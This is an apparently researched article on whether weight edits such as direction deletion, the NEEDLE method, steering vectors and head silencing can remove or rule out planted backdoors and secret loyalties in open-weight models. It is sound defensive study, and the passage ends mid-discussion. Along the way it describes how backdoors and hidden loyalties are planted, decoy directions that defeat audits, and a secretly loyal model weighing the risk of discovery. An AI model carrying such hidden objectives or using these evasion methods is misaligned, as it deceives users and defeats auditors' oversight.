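# Can editing weights show that an open model carries no hidden agenda?

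## What a buyer of downloaded weights needs to know

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, usually without the training data. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer needs only these and a short description of the architecture to run the model. Some releases are very large. Xinhua (2026), in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, put Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported a release by the French company Mistral three months later.

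Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, treat this mostly as a danger: users can switch off filters, retrain the model and pass on copies that nobody can recall, and enough further training undoes any safeguard. But editing the weights might also help a cautious user deal with a planted objective, meaning a goal or behaviour that someone deliberately trained or edited into the model and did not disclose. If further training can remove a safeguard that the developer wanted, perhaps some edit can remove a planted objective. An edit might also reveal such an objective, or give grounds for believing that the model has none. Each of these three results needs different evidence.

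### What arrives with the download

A downloader gets every parameter, and so can run the model on any input, record its internal activity, edit a copy and go back to the original if the edit goes wrong. The download usually doesn't include a record of how the model was made. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. It also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other developers' models, so the publisher of a file is often not the developer who did most of the training. Casper and colleagues note that any single participant in such a long supply chain has a chance to introduce harmful behaviour.

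A model's documentation usually doesn't tell a buyer what data it was trained on. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the records of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those that at least one user had "liked", and added the earlier models from which those were made. Of the resulting 152,246 models, only 39,942, about a quarter, could be traced to a named training dataset. Even a named dataset is only the publisher's claim, and someone who planted a hidden objective would be unlikely to list the examples used to train it.

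*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a still weaker position, in which the downloader can only type inputs and read outputs. Many users lack the skill or hardware to do more, but the assumption understates their access, because they have the weights on disk. They lack something to compare the weights with, and they don't know which input would set off the hidden behaviour.

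Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, the earlier model it was made from, helps only if the base model is itself trustworthy. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that was later used to train DeepSeek R1, and users could then exploit it to get past the model's safety guardrails. Every later version inherits tampering that happens this early, so comparing two of those versions may not reveal it.

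Malware in a model file is a separate problem from a planted objective. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models. The attackers had put hidden instructions in the chat template, the small program that formats a conversation before the model reads it, and in two cases had also appended a Windows program after the weights. A tool can rebuild such a file without changing the weights, because the file format specifies where they begin and end. A planted objective is in the weights themselves, with no such boundary between it and the rest of what the model has learned.

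### Layers, directions and adapters

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both mainly multiply vectors by weight matrices, the large grids of numbers that make up nearly all of the model's parameters.

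Neither component overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something:

x_new = x_old + f(x_old)

Here x is the token's vector and f is the attention or feed-forward step. The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts this vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A model's components pass information by adding to a shared vector x, so researchers often look for directions in it. A direction is a unit vector v associated with a concept or behaviour, and the dot product v · x measures how strongly that concept or behaviour is present. If v · x is high on requests the model refuses and low on requests it answers, v is a candidate "refusal direction". This is only a correlation, so researchers test it by changing x along v and checking whether the behaviour changes too. They can add or subtract a steering vector while the model runs,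 or permanently edit the weight matrices so that they can no longer write along v (weight orthogonalisation). Both methods require a direction, and a planted objective may not lie along a single one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, which contains everything the extra training changed. A cheap and common variety, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

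W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the strength of the change. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many. That is still enough to plant an objective, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) did with rank-16 adapters in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. A publisher can ship an adapter as a separate file, where anyone can see that it exists, or merge it into W, in which case a downloader without the base model sees only the sum of W and the change.

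### From a fixed phrase to a secret loyalty

The simplest planted objective is to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Backdoors are easy to create. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

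A trigger can also be a situation. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant in 2028 that inserts exploitable bugs only when comment conventions or naming styles make the surrounding code look American. The bugs are subtle and no more frequent than the assistant's ordinary mistakes. A careful attacker could require a further trigger, such as the name of one company, so that the developer's own tests never set off the behaviour.

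Some planted objectives have no trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes one such experiment, Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues prompted a model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions and filtered out every overt reference to the country. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining text still became pro-British. Banerjee and Aarne consider political slant the least worrying kind of subversion because it shows up in standard evaluations. That seems right for a strong slant on well-known topics, but it is less clear for a faint slant on a topic nobody thinks to test.

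The extreme case of a hidden agenda is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor chooses the model's response in advance, but one who instils a fully developed loyalty supplies only a goal. The model then has to work out who the principal is, what would help them, whether the current conversation offers a chance to act and whether acting would risk discovery. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model that is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges conversations about Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions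 towards the North Korean government's framing.

Kwon and colleagues place these cases on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Breadth of activation runs from a narrow trigger set by the attacker to the model continuously assessing every context. Breadth of action runs from one pre-specified act to whatever the model judges useful. The fixed phrase with the fixed reply is narrow on both. The coding assistant responds to a wider range of inputs but always does the same sort of thing. The Korean example is limited to certain topics but fairly free in what it does there. A password could also unlock a loyalty that is narrow in activation and unlimited in action.

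Most kinds of secret loyalty are still hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, though they expect that to change. Lamerton and Roger describe their models, which favour one politician under narrow conditions, as the first to have even a narrow secret loyalty. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project description from a research training programme, still lists as a question for new fellows how wide a range of conditions can trigger a loyalty and how wide a range of actions it can produce. A deployed model showed behaviour resembling a loyalty in July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, it was not a planted objective, and an auditor who finds favouritism still has to determine where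 it came from.

Kwon and colleagues argue that the threat deserves its own research programme because a loyalty must be to somebody, which gives defenders a starting point. They think governance and market pressure can handle openly stated loyalties, but concealed ones need technical methods. Their agenda has five parts. The first four are building test models across the two dimensions, measuring how existing defences perform on them, studying which attacks are feasible, and checking whether safety classifiers can carry backdoors. The fifth, which includes weight editing, is finding out whether anyone can detect and remove a loyalty after training.

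Researchers try out methods on test models called model organisms, to which they have given a known hidden behaviour. This lets them measure how well a method works, but model organisms may be simpler than models with real hidden agendas. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys several, including one trained to hint at a secret word that never appears in its training data. Even in that case, according to the survey, it is hard to rule out that the model has only learned which outputs go with which inputs, without representing anything as a secret. An edit that disrupts such a learned pattern might have little effect on a goal that a model pursues in many different ways.

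### Removed, exposed or absent

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted response. An edit might lower it from 95% to 2%, for example. Lamerton and Roger report a similar measure, the activation rate. They also measure selectivity, meaning how often the model stays normal when the activation condition is missing and how often it does so when the conversation concerns the wrong politician. The loyalty they study has no fixed string to search for, so a second language model read the conversations and judged whether the behaviour had appeared. It agreed with human labels on 90% of a sample of 50.

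Measuring any of these numbers requires knowing what to test. An experimenter who knows one trigger and the behaviour it produces can edit the model, measure how often the trigger still produces that behaviour, and report that a *known* behaviour was removed. Even then, a low attack success rate on the original prompts can mean either that the behaviour is gone or that it is only suppressed. If it is suppressed, the machinery behind it remains, and the behaviour can return after a little more training or in response to a differently worded prompt.

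To show that *an unknown behaviour was exposed*, an auditor has to find a previously unknown pair (t, b) for which s is high. Anyone with the weights can largely confirm a success by running the prompt again. A success also supplies the trigger and response needed for a removal test. Failure is much harder to interpret, because there may be a pair that the auditor didn't try.

The statement that *no hidden behaviour is present* means that s(t, b) is low for every trigger t and every harmful behaviour b. Successfully removing one backdoor does not establish this. Suppose an attacker plants two backdoors with unrelated trigger phrases, and the defender learns of one. The defender edits the weights, and the attack success rate for that phrase drops to zero. The result would be the same whether or not the second backdoor existed, so it cannot be used to rule the second one out. Nor can the defender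 test every remaining phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, before counting triggers that depend on a topic or a date.

An edit that removes every backdoor researchers have planted probably removes an unknown one too, if the unknown one resembles those test cases. But an attacker can choose a backdoor that doesn't resemble them and, if the edit is public, can check in advance that the backdoor survives it.

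Secret loyalties are somewhat easier to check for. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that "is this model loyal to this government?" is a well-formed question in a way that "does this model have any trigger?" is not. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals a model might be loyal to, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if technical insiders at the leading laboratories are included. An auditor could work through the shorter list and report no sign of loyalty to anyone on it. But each check takes a lot of work, because it has to cover many situations and separate favouritism from noise, and if a loyalty appears only after a password, the search is unbounded again. One defence Banerjee and Aarne recommend is to accept that we may never be certain of a model's integrity and to monitor what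 it does in use.

### What the auditor knows

An experiment's relevance to a downloader depends on what the experimenters allowed themselves to know. Lamerton and Roger grade their audits on five levels, from an auditor who knows only that models can have hidden objectives to one who knows both the principal and the activation condition. Their auditors worked without looking inside the model. When an experiment involves editing weights, it also matters whether the experimenters had the base model and the training recipe. A method that requires knowing the activation condition is of no direct use to someone who has only the weights file.

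| What the auditor knows | What it makes possible | Usual position of a downloader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Comparing the model's activity with and without it; provoking the behaviour to see what it is | Unknown |
| Planted response | Searching for inputs that produce it; training the model against it; with the trigger, measuring attack success rate | Unknown, though some kinds are guessable, such as insecure code or favour towards a named principal |
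| Base model | Computing the weight difference; running the same prompts through both models | Sometimes named in the model's published record; whether it is clean is a separate matter |
| Training recipe | Building model organisms the same way and trying the edit on them first | Rarely published in full, and a planted step would be left out |
| None of these | Editing or disturbing the model blindly and watching for odd behaviour | Common |

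## Deleting a direction from the weights

Suppose an auditor already knows a backdoor's trigger. They can run the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger, and measure how the trigger changes the residual stream vectors. If most of the change lies along one direction, the auditor can delete that direction by weight orthogonalisation. This may disable the backdoor without affecting the model's other behaviour.

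### Origins in research on refusal

The edit comes from work on why chat models turn down harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the residual-stream vectors within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

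b = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

Here μ₁ is the mean vector when the behaviour occurs, and μ₂ is the mean when it doesn't. Dividing by the length makes b a unit vector. For refusal, μ₁ comes from harmful instructions and μ₂ from harmless ones. For a backdoor, μ₁ comes from triggered prompts and μ₂ from ordinary ones.

Each layer and token position gives a different direction b. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that was best at both stopping refusals when removed from the activations and causing them when added. They found a direction that did both in every model they tested. When they added it to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

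They then made the removal permanent by changing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = (I − bbᵀ)W

These matrices are mainly the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. I is the identity matrix. The product bᵀW measures how far each column of W points along b, and the edit subtracts that much of b from each column. The residual stream is the sum of these matrices' outputs, so it can no longer have a component along b. The edited weights file runs without extra code. GPT-OSS-20B divides its feed-forward computation among many "experts", so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the edit to each expert's matrix, using the same b.

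Arditi and colleagues put the cost of the edit at under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic barely changed for most models, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say they don't know what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

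### A worked example

In two dimensions, let b = (0.6, 0.8) and let one column of W be w = (2, 1). The column's component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2b = (1.2, 1.6) gives

w′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The component along b is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

The edit has also changed the first coordinate from 2 to 0.8, which matters if the model uses that coordinate for something else. Say r = (1, 0) is the refusal direction. Its dot product with b is 0.6, so deleting b weakens refusal too. To avoid this, take only the part of b that is perpendicular to r:

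u = (I − rrᵀ)b = (0, 0.8)

Then move the column along u, just far enough to cancel its component along b:

w″ = w − u(bᵀw)/‖u‖² = (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2/0.64 = (2, −1.5)

The component along b is again 0, and the refusal component is still 2, but the column has moved by 2.5 instead of 2. The more b overlaps with r, the shorter u becomes and the further the column has to move. If b lay entirely along r, u would be zero, and no edit could remove the component along b while leaving the refusal component unchanged.

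A third coordinate can represent a second planted behaviour that the auditor doesn't know about. The direction becomes b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the column becomes (2, 1, 3). The two edits give (0.8, −0.6, 3) and (2, −1.5, 3). Neither edit changes the 3, because the third component of both b and u is zero, so the second behaviour is as strong as before.

The directions of real behaviours need not be perpendicular. If the second behaviour lay along (0, 0.6, 0.8), the plain edit would reduce the column's component along that direction from 3 to 2.04, which may or may not stop the behaviour. Backdoors that one attacker plants together may even share a direction. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, trained a LoRA adapter with three triggers and three malicious responses, then used only one of the triggers to choose what to delete. The deletion reduced attack success across all three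 from 94.4% to zero. This is encouraging, but the adapter had only eight dimensions per matrix, and all three backdoors came from the same training run. A backdoor in the full weights, or from a different attacker, could more easily lie along a separate direction.

### How NEEDLE works

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) turns this arithmetic into a backdoor-removal method called NEEDLE. The auditor must have the weights and know the trigger, but doesn't need the clean base model, the poisoned training data or any further training.

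NEEDLE starts by estimating a backdoor direction at each layer. The auditor takes 100 ordinary prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, lets the model answer all 200, and averages the residual-stream vectors over the answer tokens, separately for the ordinary and triggered prompts. NEEDLE then takes the difference between the two means and removes any part that lies along the ordinary mean, so that deleting the resulting direction, b, leaves the average ordinary activation unchanged.

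Plain deletion worked much better when Kim and colleagues averaged over whole answers. On their Gemma model, this left attack success at 5.5%, compared with 78.5% or higher when they used only the last token of the prompt, the first token of the answer, or both. They suggest that the model expresses the backdoor throughout its response and not at one position.

The second step finds the directions to protect. NEEDLE first computes a main refusal direction from 100 pairs of refused and compliant answers to harmful prompts, again as a difference of means. It then applies a singular value decomposition to the individual pairs' deviations from that mean to find the three directions along which they vary most. These four directions form the refusal subspace R.

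In one Gemma model, at a middle layer, removing the main direction cut refusals from 95.3% to 48.4% on prompts the model had previously refused. Removing the other three directions instead cut them to 26.6%, and removing all four cut them to 18%. So even refusal, the original example of a single-direction behaviour, involves more than one direction.

Backdoor directions overlap with this subspace much more than expected by chance. In a space of a few thousand dimensions, a random direction would have an overlap of under 0.05. The backdoor that produces an insult had an overlap of only 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen with the main refusal direction, but 0.40 and 0.59 with all four directions. (The toy example above used 0.6.) A backdoor that inserts code had less overlap, at 0.19 and 0.17.

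In the third step, NEEDLE edits the attention and feed-forward output matrices with the formula for w″, using all four refusal directions in place of r:

W₁ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

It does this one layer at a time, from layer 12 to layer 34. Editing the early layers as well removed the backdoor completely in one test, but lowered capability scores by about 4% instead of 0.2%.

The last step is a correction. Each edited matrix keeps its refusal component, but the later layers now receive slightly different inputs, so the refusal signal drifts. After editing each layer, NEEDLE measures the drift d in the four refusal coordinates and fits a linear map C that predicts it from z, the feed-forward block's internal activations. It chooses C to minimise

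Σ‖Cz − d‖² + λ‖C‖²

z has more features than there are examples to fit, so many maps would match the data. The second term, which makes this a ridge regression, selects one with small coefficients. NEEDLE adds the correction to the feed-forward output matrix along directions perpendicular to b, so the correction can't restore the backdoor.

### Results on six attacks

Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in two small models, Gemma-3-4B from Google and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba. The backdoors produced one of three responses: the insult "You are stupid!", a fixed refusal of a harmless request, or a line of code containing a fake API key. They paired each response with each of two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a line stating the current year, for six attacks in total. NEEDLE reduced mean attack success from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% on Qwen.

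The fairest comparison is with overwrite supervised fine-tuning, or OSFT, which also requires the trigger. (Three defences that don't require it left averages between 5% and 69%.) OSFT inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the ordinary answers. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to training a model to make the triggered response less likely, because that response may contain a good answer as well as the planted text, and the model would unlearn both.

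| Planted response | Trigger | Gemma: NEEDLE | Gemma: OSFT | Qwen: NEEDLE | Qwen: OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Word | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult | Year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal | Word | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | Year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Code | Word | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Code | Year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

On attack success alone, OSFT matches or beats NEEDLE in most of the insult and refusal cases, and its poor average comes entirely from code injection. That failure may be due more to the data than to the method. The code backdoor fires only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code, and the backdoor's training set included non-coding requests that contained the trigger but had normal answers. OSFT then trained on 100 general instructions with the trigger added, which would mostly have repeated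 what the model already did. Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts, so running OSFT on coding prompts too would better test whether deletion is the stronger method.

NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoor because the difference between triggered and ordinary answers is then largely the difference between refusing and not refusing, which NEEDLE is built to protect. Kim and colleagues therefore changed how they estimated b for this attack. They took the model's answer to the ordinary prompt and ran the model on it twice, once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered one, so that only the trigger differed. This helped them separate planted refusals from ordinary ones, but on Qwen the backdoor still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time.

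OSFT got those cases down to 0.5% but reduced safety. The two Gemma models with refusal backdoors gave harmful answers to 6.8% and 4.4% of harmful prompts beforehand, 18.7% and 23.2% after OSFT, and 15.9% and 8.7% after NEEDLE. OSFT also changed the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts more than NEEDLE did. The mean KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, was about 0.5 for OSFT on both Gemma and Qwen, compared with 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen for NEEDLE.

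Most of the evidence for protecting refusal comes from a comparison on the insult backdoor with the word trigger. On Gemma, plain deletion of b raised harmful responses by 14 points, from an already high 47.5%. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and full NEEDLE reduced it to 5.8. On Qwen, harmful responses rose by 12.8 points with plain deletion and 4.0 with NEEDLE. Averaged over all six attacks, Qwen's harmful responses fell by 3.7 points with NEEDLE, but only because they fell by 28.5 points on one attack.

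Kim and colleagues also tested NEEDLE on a larger model and on fully fine-tuned ones, but only for the insult with the word trigger. On the larger model, Gemma-3-12B, attack success fell from 100% to 0.5%. The main experiments had planted backdoors with low-rank adapters, while two further tests used full fine-tuning, which updates all the language model's parameters. In those tests, NEEDLE left attack success at 5% on Gemma-3-4B and 2% on Qwen3-4B. Deleting a single direction per layer therefore doesn't seem to work only because the adapters are small.

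All these figures are for the trigger that the experimenters used to estimate the direction, and a backdoor may respond to others. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words also set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues found alternative triggers for image classifiers that worked over 90% of the time after other defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. They recommend attacking the backdoor's direction instead of its trigger. NEEDLE does this, so it might work better against alternative triggers, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

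### How far the single-direction assumption holds

"A single direction" means different things in different experiments. Arditi and colleagues used one direction for a whole model, NEEDLE uses one per layer, and Fu and Gao used one for each of the 168 matrices that their smallest adapter modified. The choice can matter a lot. In that adapter, deleting directions shared between matrices reduced attack success from 60.4% to 24.2%, while deleting a separate direction for each matrix reduced it to zero.

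The assumption mostly holds for fixed replies to fixed triggers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that weight orthogonalisation almost always removed backdoors from image models. Fu and Gao cut attack success to zero in six of seven language-model set-ups. In the seventh, Spark-X2.6-4B, attack success fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%, apparently because the backdoor had spread over all eight of the adapter's dimensions. They had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its strength to stop the backdoor.

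Less obvious triggers are harder to disable. When the trigger was a sentence style, the double negative, the attack still worked 54.2% of the time after deleting one direction per matrix, but never after deleting six. However, Fu and Gao estimated these directions from harmless polite phrases instead of the real trigger, so a poor estimate may partly explain why deleting one direction was not enough.

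They also report that attack success remained at 27.5% to 58.3% after NEEDLE, depending on the test. But they tested their own adaptation, which differs from the original in two important ways. It protects a direction associated with ordinary output instead of refusal, and it removes the column's component along u instead of moving the column along u until its component along b is zero. In the worked example, their version gives (2, 0), which still has a component of 1.2 along b. The result therefore isn't a failed replication of NEEDLE, but it is a fair warning that backdoors and useful behaviour can overlap tightly in a small adapter.

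More worryingly, Fu and Gao found that a model can quickly relearn a backdoor after a successful deletion. They deleted one direction per matrix, confirmed that attack success was zero, and then trained the model on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the five, the backdoor worked 100% of the time. The clean base model was still at 0% after one pass and needed two. By this test, the edit had only suppressed the backdoor. When they deleted six directions on both sides of the adapter, the model no longer relearned the backdoor faster than the base model learned it. Kim and colleagues leave relearning to future work, so nobody knows whether NEEDLE's edits would last longer.

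Broad behaviours can also have directions. One example is refusal, which covers all sorts of harmful requests. Another is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one field, such as medical advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and changed the models' behaviour by intervening on those directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), projecting out a small subspace throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of responses to zero. This experiment prevented the model from learning the behaviour, which is probably easier than deleting it afterwards.

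Deleting a direction is harder when the agenda is a broad objective with a hidden condition, which none of NEEDLE's six attacks closely resembles. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted appears when a user seems to hold extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if the user acted on them. Researchers can't add that condition to a recipe request as they can add "BadMagic". The prompts with and without the condition would differ in topic, tone and how extreme the user sounds, and the difference of means would mix all of this with the loyalty. A model that worked out for itself how to help its principal would also presumably use many of the same mechanisms that it uses to help anyone else, so there may be no separate direction to delete.

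*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) shows that a publisher can also prepare weights with decoy signals that mislead the estimate of a direction, so that deleting the one estimated direction fails.

### Why the trigger is indispensable

If the auditor has the trigger, NEEDLE gives fairly good evidence that a *known* behaviour no longer appears when that trigger does. Without the trigger, the method can't be used, because its formula needs μ₁, the mean over triggered prompts. If the auditor's guesses never set off the backdoor, μ₁ − μ₂ measures only the effect of the wrong guesses. Kim and colleagues accept this and leave finding or reconstructing the trigger to other methods. When they translated their directions back into words, they got "stupid" and "idiots" for the insult backdoor and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" for the code one, along with pieces of the trigger such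 as "MAGIC". These words would be a useful clue to an unknown backdoor if computing the direction didn't already require the trigger.

Even an auditor who guesses the planted response may still fail to remove the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B. The model's developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, so that nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is perpendicular to the model's natural French direction, and probes that identify the language still classify the text as English. An auditor who suspected a switch to French could compute a French direction from ordinary text and delete it from those layers, but this would leave the backdoor's signal intact.

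Fu and Gao found a partial way around the problem for adapters that arrive separately from their base model. They added polite phrases such as "thank you" to the prompts instead of the trigger, then deleted the direction in which each adapter matrix's output changed most. This reduced attack success from 94.4% to zero in the adapter with three triggers. The method works because a low-rank adapter tends to push any change in its input along its own strongest direction, which the backdoor also uses. A cautious user could get the same protection by not loading the adapter, but would lose whatever the adapter was for. The edit also removes some of the adapter's intended effect. When Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter they had trained to give short replies, the average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

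## Subtracting a steering vector or silencing attention heads

An auditor can also subtract a steering vector or silence chosen attention heads, by setting their output to zero, while the model runs and without changing its weights. Both methods are quick to try and easy to undo, but they depend on extra code, so the backdoor returns when anyone runs the same file without that code.

Deleting a direction b removes however much of b a vector contains, while subtracting a steering vector removes a fixed amount:

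deletion: x′ = x − (b · x)b

subtraction: x′ = x − αb

Suppose the trigger raises the component along b from 0 to 2. Deletion sets the component to 0 on every prompt. Subtraction with strength α = 2 also sets it to 0 on triggered prompts, but changes it from 0 to −2 on ordinary ones. The auditor therefore has to choose α and check how the subtraction affects answers to ordinary prompts.

Steering differs little from weight editing. Zeroing a head's share of the attention output matrix permanently silences that head, and adding a constant to a layer's output works like a permanent steering vector. GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by rewriting some of its feed-forward matrices. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that this edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended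 on the current activations. The formula for deletion also describes steering of this kind.

### Finding the heads that carry a backdoor

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried both interventions on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted three backdoors using rank-16 adapters trained for 16 passes over 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. The phrase "Current year: 2024" made a model refuse harmless requests, the word "SUDO" made it comply with harmful ones, and some lines of Shakespeare made it misclassify news stories.

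Their method scores each attention head by how strongly it pushes the model towards the planted reply. They run the model on triggered prompts and average the head's output at the last token. Then they run the model on a clean prompt, replace that one head's output with the average, and measure how much likelier the planted reply becomes. The result is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE = P(y′ | x, a = ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

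Here x is the clean prompt, y′ is the planted reply and n is the reply's length in tokens. The head's output is a, and ā is its average over triggered prompts. The power 1/n converts the probability of the whole reply into an average per token. For example, a ten-token reply with a probability of 0.001 has a per-token value of about 0.5. Computing this value takes one pass through the model, whereas measuring attack success requires generating the reply token by token.

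Most heads scored close to zero. One head in a late layer of Llama raised the per-token probability of the planted refusal by about 20%.

Yu and colleagues then silenced the highest-scoring heads. Separately, they added up the mean outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to make a "backdoor vector":

V = Σ ā

They subtracted V from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in one layer. The table gives attack success rates on triggered prompts. The vector figures are for the layer that worked best, and the random vectors come from 32 randomly chosen heads.

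| Model | Planted behaviour | No edit | 32 heads silenced | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wrong category | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama | Refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen | Wrong category | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen | Refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
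| Qwen | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

According to the abstract, silencing about 3% of attention heads cuts attack success by over 90%. The same claim appears in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, but it holds for only two of the six cases, both on Llama. On Qwen's refusal backdoor, silencing 16 heads left attack success at 82.4%, and silencing 32 worked less well.

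The scores may predict the effect of silencing poorly because they measure how much a head's output helps to start the planted reply on a clean prompt. Silencing tests whether the model needs that head to produce the reply on a triggered prompt. If several heads carry the same signal, each can score highly even if silencing any one of them doesn't stop the reply.

A backdoor may also depend mainly on components other than attention heads. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that the backdoor in toy models depended mainly on feed-forward blocks. It also needed attention heads, but it worked with the clean model's heads unchanged. An auditor would learn little about such a backdoor by ranking heads.

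Subtracting V worked better than silencing the attention heads in most cases, and random vectors had little effect, so V contains something specific to the backdoor. Adding V to prompts without the trigger set off the planted behaviour in 26.6% to 100% of cases. But V is a sum of averages over triggered prompts, whereas the directions in NEEDLE are differences between triggered and ordinary prompts. V therefore also includes whatever those heads write on every prompt, and subtracting it removes that too.

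### Counting good answers instead of exact phrases

For the refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact planted sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that refused in slightly different words would therefore count as free of the backdoor.

An independent researcher later rebuilt this backdoor in both models, repeated both interventions on 256 triggered prompts that were not in the backdoor's training data, and looked at what the models wrote instead. By the exact-phrase measure, the results were close to the original ones. Silencing 32 heads in Llama left attack success at 65.2%, compared with 69.5% before. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted the answers into four groups: good, strange (an appropriate answer with something irrelevant or a small typo), wrong, and refused.

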